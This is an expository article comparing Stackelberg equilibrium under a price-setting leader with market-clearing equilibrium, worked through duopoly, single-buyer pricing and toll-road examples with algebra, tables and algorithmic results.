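# Stackelberg equilibrium in markets with a price-setting leader, compared with market-clearing equilibrium

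## The two kinds of equilibrium

A Stackelberg equilibrium is an outcome of a market or other strategic situation in which one party, the leader, moves first, cannot take its move back, and knows how the others, the followers, will respond. If the leader sets a price, the followers see it and then buy, sell or produce whatever suits them best. A market-clearing equilibrium has no leader. All buyers and sellers are price-takers, meaning that they treat prices as beyond their influence, and everyone who wants to buy at the equilibrium prices can do so. This equilibrium is also called competitive, Walrasian or Arrow–Debreu equilibrium.

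One can compute both equilibria for a single market, with the same goods, costs and tastes. They sometimes agree but often differ, and the difference depends on who controls the price and what that party knows about the others.

### The leader's problem

Take one leader and one follower. The leader chooses a price $p$. The follower sees it and chooses an action $x$, such as how many units to buy. The leader's payoff is $f(p,x)$ and the follower's is $g(p,x)$. For a firm the payoff is profit; for a consumer it is utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the consumer likes them. The follower's best response is the action that gives it the most at the price it faces:

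$$x^*(p) = \arg\max_x \, g(p,x)$$

The leader can work this out in advance. It can therefore put $x^*(p)$ in place of $x$ in its own payoff, which leaves a function of the price alone, the leader's reduced objective:

$$F(p) = f(p, x^*(p))$$

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a price $p^*$ that maximizes $F$, together with the response $x^*(p^*)$. (If the follower has several equally good responses to some price, $F$ has no definite value there until one adds a rule for ties.)

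The follower solves its problem with $p$ fixed, but the leader never gets to hold $x$ fixed. Whenever it moves the price, the response moves too, and the slope of $F$ has a term for each effect:

$$F'(p) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{dx^*}{dp}$$

When a seller raises its price, the first term is the extra revenue on the units it already sells, and the second is the profit it would have made on the sales it loses.

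When there are several followers, the best choice for each can depend on what the others choose. Two shops that buy from the same wholesaler also compete with each other, so the best order for one depends on the other's order as well as on the wholesale price. The standard tool for this is Nash equilibrium, which *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can earn more by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium, as long as players may choose among their options at random.

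Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, put the two ideas together. After the leader commits to $p$, each follower $i$ picks an action $x_i$, and $x^*(p)$ now stands for the whole list of actions in the Nash equilibrium that the followers play among themselves at that price:

$$g_i(p, x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \geq g_i(p, x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every follower } i \text{ and every alternative } x_i$$

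Here $x_{-i}^*$ means the actions of all the followers except $i$. The leader maximizes $F(p) = f(p, x^*(p))$ as before. Niu and colleagues write everything as costs to minimize, so their inequality is reversed. They also assume the followers' game is regular enough to have exactly one Nash equilibrium for each choice the leader makes. This assumption is restrictive, because without it the leader may not know which equilibrium its price will bring about.

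### Stackelberg's two firms

Stackelberg equilibrium is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946), a German economist whose book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* came out in 1934. On the first page of the English translation, *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), von Stackelberg observes that economists already understood monopoly well, as they did markets with many competitors, where price does not depend on any individual's behaviour, but still disagreed about the forms in between.

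Stackelberg's best-known contribution concerns two firms that sell the same good and choose quantities. Neither firm sets the price, which depends on their total output. Augustin Cournot had analysed such a pair in 1838, assuming that neither firm had an advantage over the other. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) works through both versions in algebra. For a numerical comparison, let the price be 14 minus total output, and let each unit cost 2 to make.

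If firm 2 makes $q_2$ units, firm 1 earns $(12 - q_1 - q_2)q_1$, and its best response is $(12 - q_2)/2$. Similarly, firm 2's best response is $(12 - q_1)/2$. In Cournot's equilibrium each quantity is a best response to the other, which happens only when both firms make 4 units. The price is 6 and each firm earns 16.

Now let firm 1 lead. It knows that firm 2 will respond with $(12 - q_1)/2$, and substituting this gives the reduced objective

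$$F(q_1) = \left(12 - q_1 - \frac{12 - q_1}{2}\right) q_1 = 6q_1 - \frac{q_1^2}{2}$$

with its maximum at $q_1 = 6$. Firm 2 responds with 3 units, the price drops to 5, and the profits are 18 for the leader and 9 for the follower. The two-term slope formula explains why the leader expands. At Cournot's 4 units the direct effect of making a little more is zero, since 4 is already a best response to 4. But each extra unit from the leader makes the follower cut back by half a unit, and that props up the price on everything the leader sells.

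This outcome depends on the leader's commitment to its output. Once the follower has chosen 3 units, the leader would earn more (20.25) by cutting its output to 4.5. A follower who expected that cut would have produced more than 3.

Later writers kept the order of moves from von Stackelberg's 1934 model but not the rest of it. According to Salas, mathematicians returned to the subject in the 1970s and now use "Stackelberg game" for any optimization problem that contains another party's optimization problem. In Salas's examples, the leader may be a company setting road tolls or a defender deciding where to send security patrols. Niu and colleagues list pricing in markets among the standard uses. A price-setting leader is therefore a natural extension of the 1934 model. Salas adds that one may even drop the idea of a game between two parties and treat the follower's problem as the leader's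 model of how the world will react. Game theorists prefer to stress the sequence of moves. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in praise of von Stackelberg's translated book that the model anticipated subgame-perfect equilibrium by many years. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every planned response would also be worth carrying out if the occasion arose.

### Prices that nobody sets

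Market clearing is the older idea. Léon Walras, in work of 1874–77, described an entire economy as a system of simultaneous equations: consumers' demands, producers' supplies, and the requirement that the two be equal in every market. The modern definition is due to Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. Their economy has a finite list of goods, and the same good at a different place or date counts as a different good. Producers turn some goods into others. Consumers start out with stocks of goods, can sell their labour, and own shares in the producers' profits. An equilibrium is a list of prices, production plans and consumption bundles that meets four conditions:

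1. Each producer's plan earns the highest profit possible at the given prices.
2. Each consumer's bundle has the highest utility among the bundles that the consumer can afford, counting wages, sales of initial stocks and dividends as income.
3. Prices are non-negative, and not all of them are zero.
4. No good is in excess demand, and any good in excess supply has a price of zero.

Excess demand is the quantity demanded minus the quantity supplied, where supply includes initial stocks. If $z$ is the list of excess demands, one for each good, condition 4 is $z \leq 0$ and $p \cdot z = 0$. This is equivalent to the condition as stated in words. No price is negative and no excess demand is positive, so each good's price times its excess demand is zero or less, and these products can add up to zero only if each is zero. Suppose a spring yields 10 buckets of water a day and people want only 7 even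 when it is free. Excess demand is then −3, and the market is in equilibrium only at a price of zero.

Under these conditions, the two firms above are price takers with a unit cost of 2. Each would want to produce without limit at any price above 2 and nothing at any price below it, so only a price of exactly 2 satisfies condition 1 and gives buyers the quantity they want. Buyers then take 12 units, compared with 9 under Stackelberg's leader, and profits are zero. The conditions don't determine how the two firms split the 12 units.

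Under the four conditions, nobody chooses prices. They are unknowns to solve for, and it is not obvious that a solution exists. Walras noted that his system had as many equations as unknowns. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) called this "an argument that cannot convince a mathematician". The single equation $x^2 = -1$ has one unknown but no real solution. Even if a solution exists, it may make no economic sense, for example if it includes a negative wage.

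In 1933, Stackelberg criticized Gustav Cassel's simplified version of Walras's system, which required every resource to be fully used. If there are more resources than products, the output quantities have too many equations to satisfy. Stackelberg saw that some resources would then be in surplus and free, but he concluded that dropping their equations left the rest of the system undetermined. Arrow and Debreu show that this conclusion was wrong, because each dropped equation is replaced by one that sets the price of that resource to zero, as Condition 4 requires.

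Abraham Wald gave the first existence proofs in Vienna in 1935–36, under assumptions that Mäler called unrealistic in the *Award ceremony speech* for Debreu's prize. Few economists noticed them. Arrow and Debreu published a more general theorem in 1954, using an imaginary participant who picks the prices in their proof, and Lionel McKenzie published his own proof the same year. Arrow and Debreu's first theorem guarantees an equilibrium if every consumer starts with some of every good to sell and some conditions on technology and tastes hold. They themselves call the assumption about consumers' starting goods "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem instead assumes, with some further conditions, that everyone can supply some kind of productive labour. Neither theorem shows how a market would reach the equilibrium prices or whether there is only one set of them.

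### Concave and quasi-concave functions

How hard it is for a leader to find its best price depends on the shape of $F$. A function of one variable is concave, in the definition that Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, uses, if no straight line joining two points of its graph rises above the graph:

$$F((1-\lambda)a + \lambda b) \geq (1-\lambda)F(a) + \lambda F(b) \quad \text{for all } a, b \text{ and all } \lambda \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

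A function with a second derivative is concave exactly when that derivative is never positive. Any point where a concave function has zero slope is a global maximum, so a leader who finds such a point doesn't need to search further.

Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity. It requires that, for every height, the points where the function reaches at least that height form a convex set, which for one variable means an interval without gaps. A quasi-concave function of one variable therefore only rises, only falls, or rises and then falls. Osborne's *3.4 Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity* gives the example of a mountain that gets steeper towards the top. A straight line from the summit to a point on the slope lies above the surface, so the surface is not concave, but the mountain has a single peak. Zero slope does not guarantee a maximum, as it does for a concave function. For example, $x^3$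 is quasi-concave and flat at $x = 0$, which is not a maximum. A function with two separate peaks is not quasi-concave, and a leader at the lower peak would find every small price change unprofitable and have no indication that a higher peak exists.

In the two-firm example, $F$ is concave because demand is linear, which makes the leader's problem easy to solve. In general, $F$ need not be concave, even when both payoffs are concave in $x$. Suppose $f(p,x) = x$ and $g(p,x) = -(x - h(p))^2$ for some function $h$. The follower's best response is $h(p)$, so $F(p) = h(p)$, and $h$ can have any shape.

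Price-takers do not face this problem. At given prices, a producer's profit is a linear function of its production plan, and Arrow and Debreu assume that the set of feasible plans is convex, so a plan that is more profitable than all nearby plans is also more profitable than every other feasible plan. Their assumptions about consumers imply that utility is quasi-concave.

### Efficiency

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no rearrangement of goods or productive resources can make one person better off without making anyone else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, under suitable assumptions about tastes and technology, every market-clearing equilibrium is Pareto efficient. By the second, every Pareto-efficient allocation is a market-clearing equilibrium at some prices, provided that preferences and production possibilities are convex and that wealth is initially distributed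 so that each person can just afford their part of the allocation at those prices.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is not guaranteed to be efficient. In the two-firm example, the leader and the follower together sell 9 units at a price of 5. Some buyer would pay almost 5 for one more small unit that costs 2 to make, so a private sale at 3 would benefit both sides if it left all other sales unchanged. Still, the theorems are statements about models, and Mäler warned that they do not amount to a recommendation of laissez-faire, since somebody has to find out how far a real economy meets their conditions. Efficiency is also a weak standard, because an allocation that gives everything to one person can be Pareto efficient.

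For a leader who sets a price, the two definitions differ as follows.

| | Stackelberg equilibrium | Market-clearing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | The leader, who commits to it before the followers act | Nobody; the price is whatever satisfies the four conditions |
| What each party takes as given | Followers: the leader's price and one another's actions. Leader: the rule $x^*(p)$ by which the followers respond | Every party: all prices |
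| What must balance | Nothing, beyond each party doing its best; unsold stock or unserved buyers may remain | Demand may not exceed supply for any good, and must equal it for every good with a positive price |

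## One seller pricing to one buyer

The smallest market with a price-setting leader has one seller, one buyer and one good. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) uses such a market to show that a leader's profit need not be a concave function of its price, even when both sides have very simple payoffs. The buyer values any quantity $x \ge 0$ at $\sqrt{x}$ in money. Each unit costs the seller 1 to make. The seller commits to a price $p$ per unit, and the buyer then decides how much to buy.

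The buyer's payoff is $\sqrt{x} - px$. A little more of the good is worth $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ per unit, which falls as the buyer gets more, so the buyer stops when it has fallen to the price:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^*(p) = \frac{1}{4p^2}$$

Doubling the price therefore cuts sales to a quarter. The seller earns $p - 1$ on each unit, and its reduced objective is

$$F(p) = (p-1)\cdot\frac{1}{4p^2} = \frac{1}{4p} - \frac{1}{4p^2}, \qquad F'(p) = \frac{2-p}{4p^3}$$

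Profit rises until the price reaches 2 and falls after that, so the seller charges 2. The buyer takes 1/16 of a unit and pays 1/8, of which 1/16 covers the cost and 1/16 is profit.

Commitment matters here, as it did for the firm that led in quantities. A price of 2 is the seller's best reply to the buyer's whole demand rule, but not to a fixed quantity of 1/16. If the buyer had already promised to take 1/16 of a unit at any price, the seller would charge more than 2.

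### The shape of the profit function

The second derivative of profit is

$$F''(p) = \frac{p-3}{2p^4}$$

so $F$ is concave at prices below 3 and convex at prices above 3.

| Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.1111 | 0.0556 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0556 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 |
| 6 | 0.0069 | 0.0347 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0273 |

$F$ is not concave, because the straight line between the profits at prices of 4 and 8 passes through 0.0371 at a price of 6, above the actual profit of 0.0347. It has only one peak, though, so it is quasi-concave.

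Roth and colleagues conclude that generic methods for concave functions cannot maximize this profit efficiently. That seems too pessimistic for a single good, because a seller who knows that profit has one peak can compare two nearby prices, discard every price on the worse side, and repeat. But methods that rely on curvature do fail. Newton's method fits a parabola to the function at the current price and jumps to the parabola's turning point. At a price of 4 the parabola opens upwards, so the turning point is its lowest point. The method jumps to 8, then to 12.8, and keeps moving away from the peak at 2. With many goods there is no simple way to discard half of the possible prices, so the lack of concavity is a more serious obstacle.

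### Why the response bends the profit function

The seller's payoff before substitution, $f(p,x) = (p-1)x$, is a straight line in $p$ if $x$ stays fixed and a straight line in $x$ if $p$ stays fixed. The bend appears only after the buyer's response replaces $x$. By the chain rule,

$$F'(p) = x^*(p) + (p-1)\frac{dx^*}{dp}$$

and differentiating again gives

$$F''(p) = 2\frac{dx^*}{dp} + (p-1)\frac{d^2x^*}{dp^2} = -\frac{1}{p^3} + \frac{3(p-1)}{2p^4}$$

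The slope of demand lowers $F''$, while its curvature raises $F''$ because demand flattens out as the price rises. The curvature effect grows relative to the slope effect as the seller's margin $p - 1$ increases, and the two cancel at a price of 3. A seller who already charges a high price has few sales left to lose, so each further increase reduces profit by less than the one before.

The curvature of demand depends on the buyer's tastes, not on the seller's payoff. If demand were linear, its curvature would be zero and profit would be concave in price.

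Xiao and Chen (2024), in *Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization*, describe the same thing in general terms, as a distortion of the leader's objective by a response that the leader cannot control directly. In one of their examples both parties minimize a cost. The leader chooses $u$ and has the cost $\frac12(u - 2\sin v)^2$; the follower chooses $v$ and has the cost $\frac12(u-v)^2$. The follower's best response is just to copy the leader. As a function of $u$ and $v$ together, the leader's cost is flat only where it is zero. After substitution it becomes $\frac12(u - 2\sin u)^2$, which has a local minimum near $u = 7.33$, where the cost is about 15.7, although the leader could have had a cost of zero at $u = 0$. Xiao and Chen also show that the reduced objective can fail to be convex even if both costs are convex in the two choices together. (A response can also jump, as it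 does when drivers have a free alternative to a toll road.)

### Choosing the quantity instead of the price

In the square-root market there is a way around the problem. Sales fall steadily as the price rises, so each positive quantity has exactly one price that leads the buyer to choose it, $p = 1/(2\sqrt{x})$. The seller can treat the quantity as its choice and work back to the price. Profit is then

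$$r(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}}\cdot x - x = \frac{\sqrt{x}}{2} - x$$

The second derivative of profit with respect to quantity is $-1/(8x^{3/2})$, which is negative everywhere, so profit is concave in quantity. The slope is zero where $1/(4\sqrt{x}) = 1$, which gives $x = 1/16$ and a price of 2, as before.

Only the scale on the horizontal axis has changed; the seller's options and profits are the same. The prices above 3, where profit was convex, now correspond to quantities between zero and 1/36. Stretching or squeezing an axis can change how a curve bends but cannot add or remove a peak, which is why profit had a single peak in price.

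Roth and colleagues extend the argument to a seller of $d$ goods. Now $x$ is a bundle, a list of quantities, $p$ is a list of prices, and the buyer's payoff is $v(x) - p\cdot x$, where $v(x)$ is the money value of the bundle. Their theorem has four conditions:

- $v$ is differentiable.
- $v$ is concave.
- $v$ is homogeneous of some degree $k$, which means that multiplying every quantity by $\sigma$ multiplies the value by $\sigma^k$.
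- The seller's cost $c(x)$ is convex.

Then profit is a concave function of the bundle. The proof is short. Several price lists may lead the buyer to the same bundle, and the one that brings in the most revenue charges for each good exactly what a little more of it is worth to the buyer, $p = \nabla v(x)$. Revenue is then $\nabla v(x)\cdot x$. By a theorem of Euler's about homogeneous functions, this equals $k\,v(x)$, so

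$$r(x) = k\,v(x) - c(x)$$

which is a concave function minus a convex one. Homogeneity does the real work here, and Roth and colleagues describe it as more restrictive than their other assumptions. Since $v$ is also concave, $k$ cannot exceed 1.

Revenue is always the fraction $k$ of the bundle's value to the buyer. At the seller's best bundle, if the buyer takes some of every good and no quantity limit binds, $k\nabla v(x) = \nabla c(x)$, so the price of each good is its marginal cost divided by $k$. For the square root, $k = 1/2$, so the price is twice the marginal cost. If a buyer with $k = 1/2$ faces two goods that cost 1 and 3 to make, the seller charges 2 and 6, however the buyer's tastes combine the two goods.

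Two standard families of utility functions satisfy the conditions:

| Family | Value of the bundle | Restrictions | Degree $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | $\left(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^{\rho}\right)^{\beta}$ | $\alpha_i, \rho, \beta > 0$; $\rho < 1$; $\rho\beta < 1$ | $\rho\beta$ |
| Cobb–Douglas | $\prod_i x_i^{\alpha_i}$ | $\alpha_i > 0$; $\sum_i \alpha_i < 1$ | $\sum_i \alpha_i$ |

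The square root belongs to both.

Homogeneity is sufficient but not necessary. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) considers many buyers who each want one unit and would pay different amounts for it. If the logarithm of demand is strictly concave in price, profit is strictly concave in quantity. Linear demand meets this condition, although the value function behind it is not homogeneous. The square-root buyer's demand does not, since the logarithm of $1/(4p^2)$ is convex, so neither condition implies the other. As the unit cost rises, the markup shrinks under log-concave demand but grows under homogeneity. The square-root buyer, for example, pays $2c$ for a good that costs $c$.

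Firms with many competing products can use the same change of variable. In the multinomial logit model, each customer picks one product or none, with probabilities that depend on all the prices. *Tractable Profit Maximization over Multiple Attributes under Discrete Choice Models* (2020) reviews results showing that expected profit is concave in the products' market shares. *Robust Product-line Pricing under Generalized Extreme Value Models* (2019) takes a problem that is not convex in prices and makes it convex by using purchase probabilities as the variables. *Constrained Nested-Logit Pricing* (2026) also applies a one-to-one substitution, to a model that groups similar products, but the remaining interactions still require a global search.

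### Learning the best price from purchases

All of this assumes that the seller knows the buyer's utility function, which real sellers rarely do. Roth and colleagues suppose instead that the seller posts prices and observes only what the buyer takes and the resulting profit. Profit is concave in the bundle the buyer takes, so the seller would like to search over bundles, but it can only set prices. Their method therefore searches over bundles and, for each one it tries, runs a second search for prices that lead the buyer to choose it.

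The inner search looks for prices at which the buyer will choose a given target bundle $\hat{x}$. After each purchase the seller updates its prices by the rule

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,\big(x^*(p_t) - \hat{x}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the buyer took too much of a good, its price goes up; if too little, its price goes down. The seller keeps prices within fixed bounds and finally uses the average of all the prices it tried. Take the square-root buyer, a target of 1/16, a step size of 8 and a starting price of 1. The price moves to 2.5, then to 2.32, 2.19 and 2.11, on its way to 2.

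Roth and colleagues call this procedure "tâtonnement-like", after Walras's word for the groping by which a market might find its equilibrium prices. The comparison is apt. If $\hat{x}$ were a fixed supply, $x^*(p) - \hat{x}$ would be excess demand, and the inner search would be looking for the price that clears the market. It succeeds because the function

$$G(p) = \max_x \big[v(x) - p\cdot(x - \hat{x})\big]$$

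is convex in prices whatever the buyer's tastes, has slope $\hat{x} - x^*(p)$, and is lowest at the prices that lead the buyer to $\hat{x}$. For the square-root buyer and a target of 1/16, $G(p) = 1/(4p) + p/16$, with its minimum at 2. So profit is an awkward function of price, but finding the price for a given quantity is a convex problem. For the method to work, $v$ must also be strongly concave, meaning that it curves by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Otherwise prices that are nearly right could produce a bundle that is far off.

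The outer search picks the targets using an existing algorithm that maximizes concave functions from slightly inaccurate values. Each value requires a complete inner search. For $d$ goods, the outer search tries about $d^{4.5}$ bundles, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of purchases the seller has to observe is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the shortfall in profit the seller will tolerate. If the buyer always responds exactly, a faster inner search reduces the total to about $d^{6.5}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

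The number of observations is polynomial in the number of goods, which computer scientists count as efficient, but it may still be too large for a shop. With ten goods, $d^{6.5}$ is about 3 million, and a shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 8,000 years to make that many observations. This figure is based on an upper bound and ignores constants, so the method may need far fewer observations in practice.

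The same two searches work for other leaders if the follower's payoff is strongly concave in its own action and linear in the leader's action, and the leader's payoff is concave as a function of the follower's action. Roth and colleagues apply them to road tolls and to pay contracts. They do not resolve the case where a new buyer with different tastes arrives each round. The average purchase of many sensible buyers may not be what any single buyer with a well-behaved utility function would choose, so the argument for the inner search no longer holds.

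A single buyer who returns every round raises another difficulty, because the buyer may hold back now to get lower prices later. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) uses a "No Learning Theorem" for this kind of repeated pricing, under which no policy of changing prices over time beats the best fixed price. The result is fragile, since the best policy can be very different if the prices available to the seller do not coincide with the buyer's possible valuations. Still, the procedure of Roth and colleagues needs a buyer who treats each purchase as the last.

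### Following the slope of profit

Other methods adjust the leader's choice step by step in the direction that improves $F$. This requires knowing how the response changes with the price. With several followers, the direct calculation solves for their Nash equilibrium and then inverts a matrix of second derivatives of their payoffs, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

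The method Niu and colleagues published in 2025 needs only first derivatives. It adds a penalty to the leader's cost, equal to a number $\lambda$ times the total amount by which the followers fall short of their best responses. The actions that minimize this penalized cost differ slightly from the true responses, in the leader's favour, and the difference indicates how sensitive the followers are.

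To see why this works in the square-root market, imagine a second buyer who has the same tastes but also gives the seller's profit a weight of $1/\lambda$. At a price of 3 and with $\lambda = 10$, the real buyer takes $x^* = 0.0278$ units, while the imaginary buyer's tilted response is $y = 0.0319$. The estimated slope of profit is $y - \lambda(y - x^*) = -0.00921$, against a true slope of $-0.00926$. The error shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The full method repeatedly approximates the followers' equilibrium, computes the tilted responses, moves the leader's choice, and raises $\lambda$.

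Niu and colleagues prove that with $k$ followers the method reaches an $\epsilon$-stationary point within $O(k^2\epsilon^{-6-\alpha})$ first-derivative evaluations, where $\alpha$ is an arbitrarily small positive number. At such a point the slope of $F$ is at most $\epsilon$ in size and the followers are within $\epsilon$ of their best responses. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by slightly more than 64. As written, the theorem does not cover a buyer who pays price times quantity, because it requires each follower's cost to be jointly strongly convex in the leader's and follower's choices, and a bill of $p \cdot x$ is not. This condition may be stronger than necessary, since a key step of the proof uses convexity only in the follower's own action.

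A price where profit is nearly flat can be far from the best price. In the square-root market, the slope of profit at a price of 20 is about $-0.0006$. That price counts as stationary with $\epsilon = 0.001$, but profit there is 0.0119, less than a fifth of the maximum. A smaller $\epsilon$ solves the problem in this market because the slope is exactly zero only at 2. It would not help the leader in Xiao and Chen's example, where the slope is exactly zero at 7.33. Xiao and Chen note that finding the global optimum of such two-level problems is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

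Researchers often look for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no nearby price list does better for the leader, instead of a global one. Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2023), in *On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games*, do this for an authority that sets the price of charging for competing fleets of electric taxis. In some of their games the best price list is not unique, because if every fleet has a fixed total amount of charging to do, raising every station's price by the same amount changes nobody's choice of station. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) uses the curvature of the objectives to reject stationary points that are not local equilibria, and it found valid local equilibria in all 500 of its test problems. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) restarts its search from many random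 points, but its result relies on the assumption that at least one restart reaches the global maximum.

Standard gradient methods can also fail when the followers have more than one equilibrium for the same choice by the leader. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) shows this with an example of one leader and two followers.

### The same market without a leader

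Now suppose both sides take the price as given. As with the two firms that chose quantities, only a price equal to the unit cost, here 1, clears the market. At that price, the seller is willing to supply any quantity, and the buyer wants $1/(4\cdot 1^2) = 1/4$ of a unit.

Total surplus is what the good is worth to the buyer minus what it cost to make. The payment doesn't change total surplus, because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

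| | Seller leads | Market clears |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 1 |
| Quantity | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Buyer's surplus | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Seller's profit | 1/16 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 3/16 | 1/4 |

When the seller leads, the buyer's surplus falls by 1/8 and the seller's profit rises by 1/16. Total surplus therefore falls by 1/16, a quarter of its maximum. This is the net value of the 3/16 of a unit that the buyer would have bought at a price of 1 but does not buy at 2. The market-clearing quantity maximizes total surplus, $v(x) - c(x)$. The loss arises because the seller instead maximizes profit, $\frac12 v(x) - c(x)$, as if the good were worth only half as much to the buyer.

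The loss does not disappear as $k$ approaches 1, even though the leader's price, cost divided by $k$, approaches the market-clearing price. Suppose the buyer values $x$ units at $x^{0.9}$ and the unit cost is still 1. The seller charges 1.11, only 11% above the market-clearing price, but this buyer is so sensitive to price that they buy 0.12 units instead of 0.35. Total surplus is 74% of the maximum, slightly worse than the 75% in the square-root market.

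## A toll road whose users have a free alternative

The square-root buyer responds to a slightly higher price by buying slightly less, but many followers face a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a company owns a fast road that runs beside a slow, free one. Three travellers each have one trip to make. Ana would pay up to 9 to avoid the free road, Ben up to 5 and Cleo up to 4. The company commits to a single toll, and the travellers then choose their roads. The fast road never gets crowded, and it costs nothing to run, so the company's profit equals its revenue.

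At a toll of $p$, a traveller who values the fast road at $v$ gains $v - p$ by using it and nothing by taking the free road. The traveller therefore pays if $p < v$ and stays away if $p > v$. Assume for now that a traveller pays when $p = v$. The company's reduced objective is then the toll times the number of travellers who value the road at $p$ or more:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 3p & \text{if } 0 \le p \le 4 \\ 2p & \text{if } 4 < p \le 5 \\ p & \text{if } 5 < p \le 9 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 9 \end{cases}$$

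| Toll | Who pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 6 |
| 4 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 12 |
| 4.01 | Ana, Ben | 8.02 |
| 5 | Ana, Ben | 10 |
| 5.01 | Ana | 5.01 |
| 7 | Ana | 7 |
| 9 | Ana | 9 |
| 9.01 | Nobody | 0 |

As the toll rises, revenue increases linearly but drops each time a traveller switches to the free alternative. It peaks at 12 with a toll of 4, at 10 with a toll of 5 and at 9 with a toll of 9, so the best toll is 4. Revenue is not quasi-concave in the toll, unlike the seller's profit in the square-root market.

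### Why small steps miss the best toll

Suppose the company currently charges 9. If it raises the toll to 9.01, it loses Ana and earns nothing, and if it cuts the toll to 8.99, it earns 8.99. Both changes reduce revenue, so 9 looks like the right toll. To earn more, the company would have to cut the toll by at least 4 in a single step, because revenue falls with the toll until the toll reaches 5, where revenue jumps to 10.

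Following the slope of revenue does not help either. The slope equals the number of people who pay, because the chain-rule term for lost sales is zero except at tolls of 4, 5 and 9, where revenue jumps and the term is undefined. Apart from those jumps, the slope is positive at every toll where the company earns anything. A company that starts at 6 and follows the slope will raise its toll until Ana leaves. Above 9 the slope is zero, so it gives the company no direction.

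In the square-root market, the seller could avoid an awkward profit function by choosing the quantity instead of the price. That happens to work here too, because the company can earn at most 9 from one user, 10 from two and 12 from three. If it adds users one at a time, its revenue rises with each one, so it continues until it has all three. But if Ben's value were 4 instead of 5, the maximum revenues would be 9, 8 and 12, and the company would stop at one user. So when users make yes-or-no choices, profit can have separate peaks in quantity as well as in price.

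With one road and known values, the company can find the best toll by comparing three possible tolls. The best toll always equals some traveller's value, because at any toll between two of these values the company could charge a little more without losing anyone.

### Ties

At a toll of exactly 4, Cleo is indifferent between the roads, and the company's revenue is 12 if she takes the toll road and 8 if she doesn't. Game theorists have two standard rules for such ties. In an optimistic, or strong, Stackelberg equilibrium, a follower with several best responses picks the one best for the leader. In a pessimistic, or weak, equilibrium, the follower picks the one worst for the leader.

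| Toll | Revenue if ties favour the company | Revenue if ties go against it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 11.97 | 11.97 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

The best toll is 4 under the optimistic rule, but there is no best toll under the pessimistic rule, because the company can bring its revenue as close to 12 as it likes without reaching it. For example, a toll of 3.99 earns 11.97 and a toll of 3.999 earns 11.997.

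This difference is general. Salas proves that the optimistic problem has a solution if both payoffs are continuous, the leader chooses from a closed and bounded set, and the follower's options do not change abruptly with the leader's choice. Where the leader's payoff jumps, the optimistic rule assigns the higher of the two values, so the leader can reach the peak. Under the pessimistic rule, which assigns the lower value, the leader can only get close to it. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* shows similarly that, for risk-averse players, an optimistic equilibrium exists but a pessimistic one may not, even when each side has only two actions.

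Most work on pricing uses the optimistic rule. *Solving Stackelberg Vertex Cover on trees using split and join* (Scheder and Tantow, 2026) gives the usual justification that a leader can enforce the favourable response by slightly cutting the price of each item it wants to sell. On the toll road, such a cut costs the company almost nothing. But the argument depends on tiny cuts being possible. If the law required tolls in whole numbers, the company could still earn 12 under the optimistic rule, but under the pessimistic rule its best toll would be 3, for a revenue of 9.

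Salas describes another remedy, which is to plan for followers who settle for any response within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of their best. Let Cleo choose the probability $y$ with which she takes the fast road, so that her expected gain is $(4-p)y$. If the toll is below $4 - \varepsilon$, she is within $\varepsilon$ of her best as long as

$$y \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{4-p}$$

Her worst acceptable response now falls gradually from near 1 to 0 as the toll rises, so the company's guaranteed revenue is continuous and has a maximum. If all three travellers behave like this with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best toll is about 3.88, which guarantees an expected revenue of about 11.27. The company gives up more than a token amount because a traveller who gains little from the toll road can't be relied on to take it.

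### Randomized commitments

Ties become harder to avoid when a leader commits to a lottery. Suppose again that tolls must be whole numbers, and that Cleo would now pay up to 4.3. If the company charges 4, all three travellers strictly prefer the toll road, and it earns 12. It can instead announce that it will draw the toll after the travellers have chosen their roads, charging 5 with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise. If the travellers care only about the average toll, 4.3, Ana and Ben will use the toll road and Cleo is indifferent between the two roads. The company earns 12.9 on average if she uses the toll road and 8.6 if she does not.

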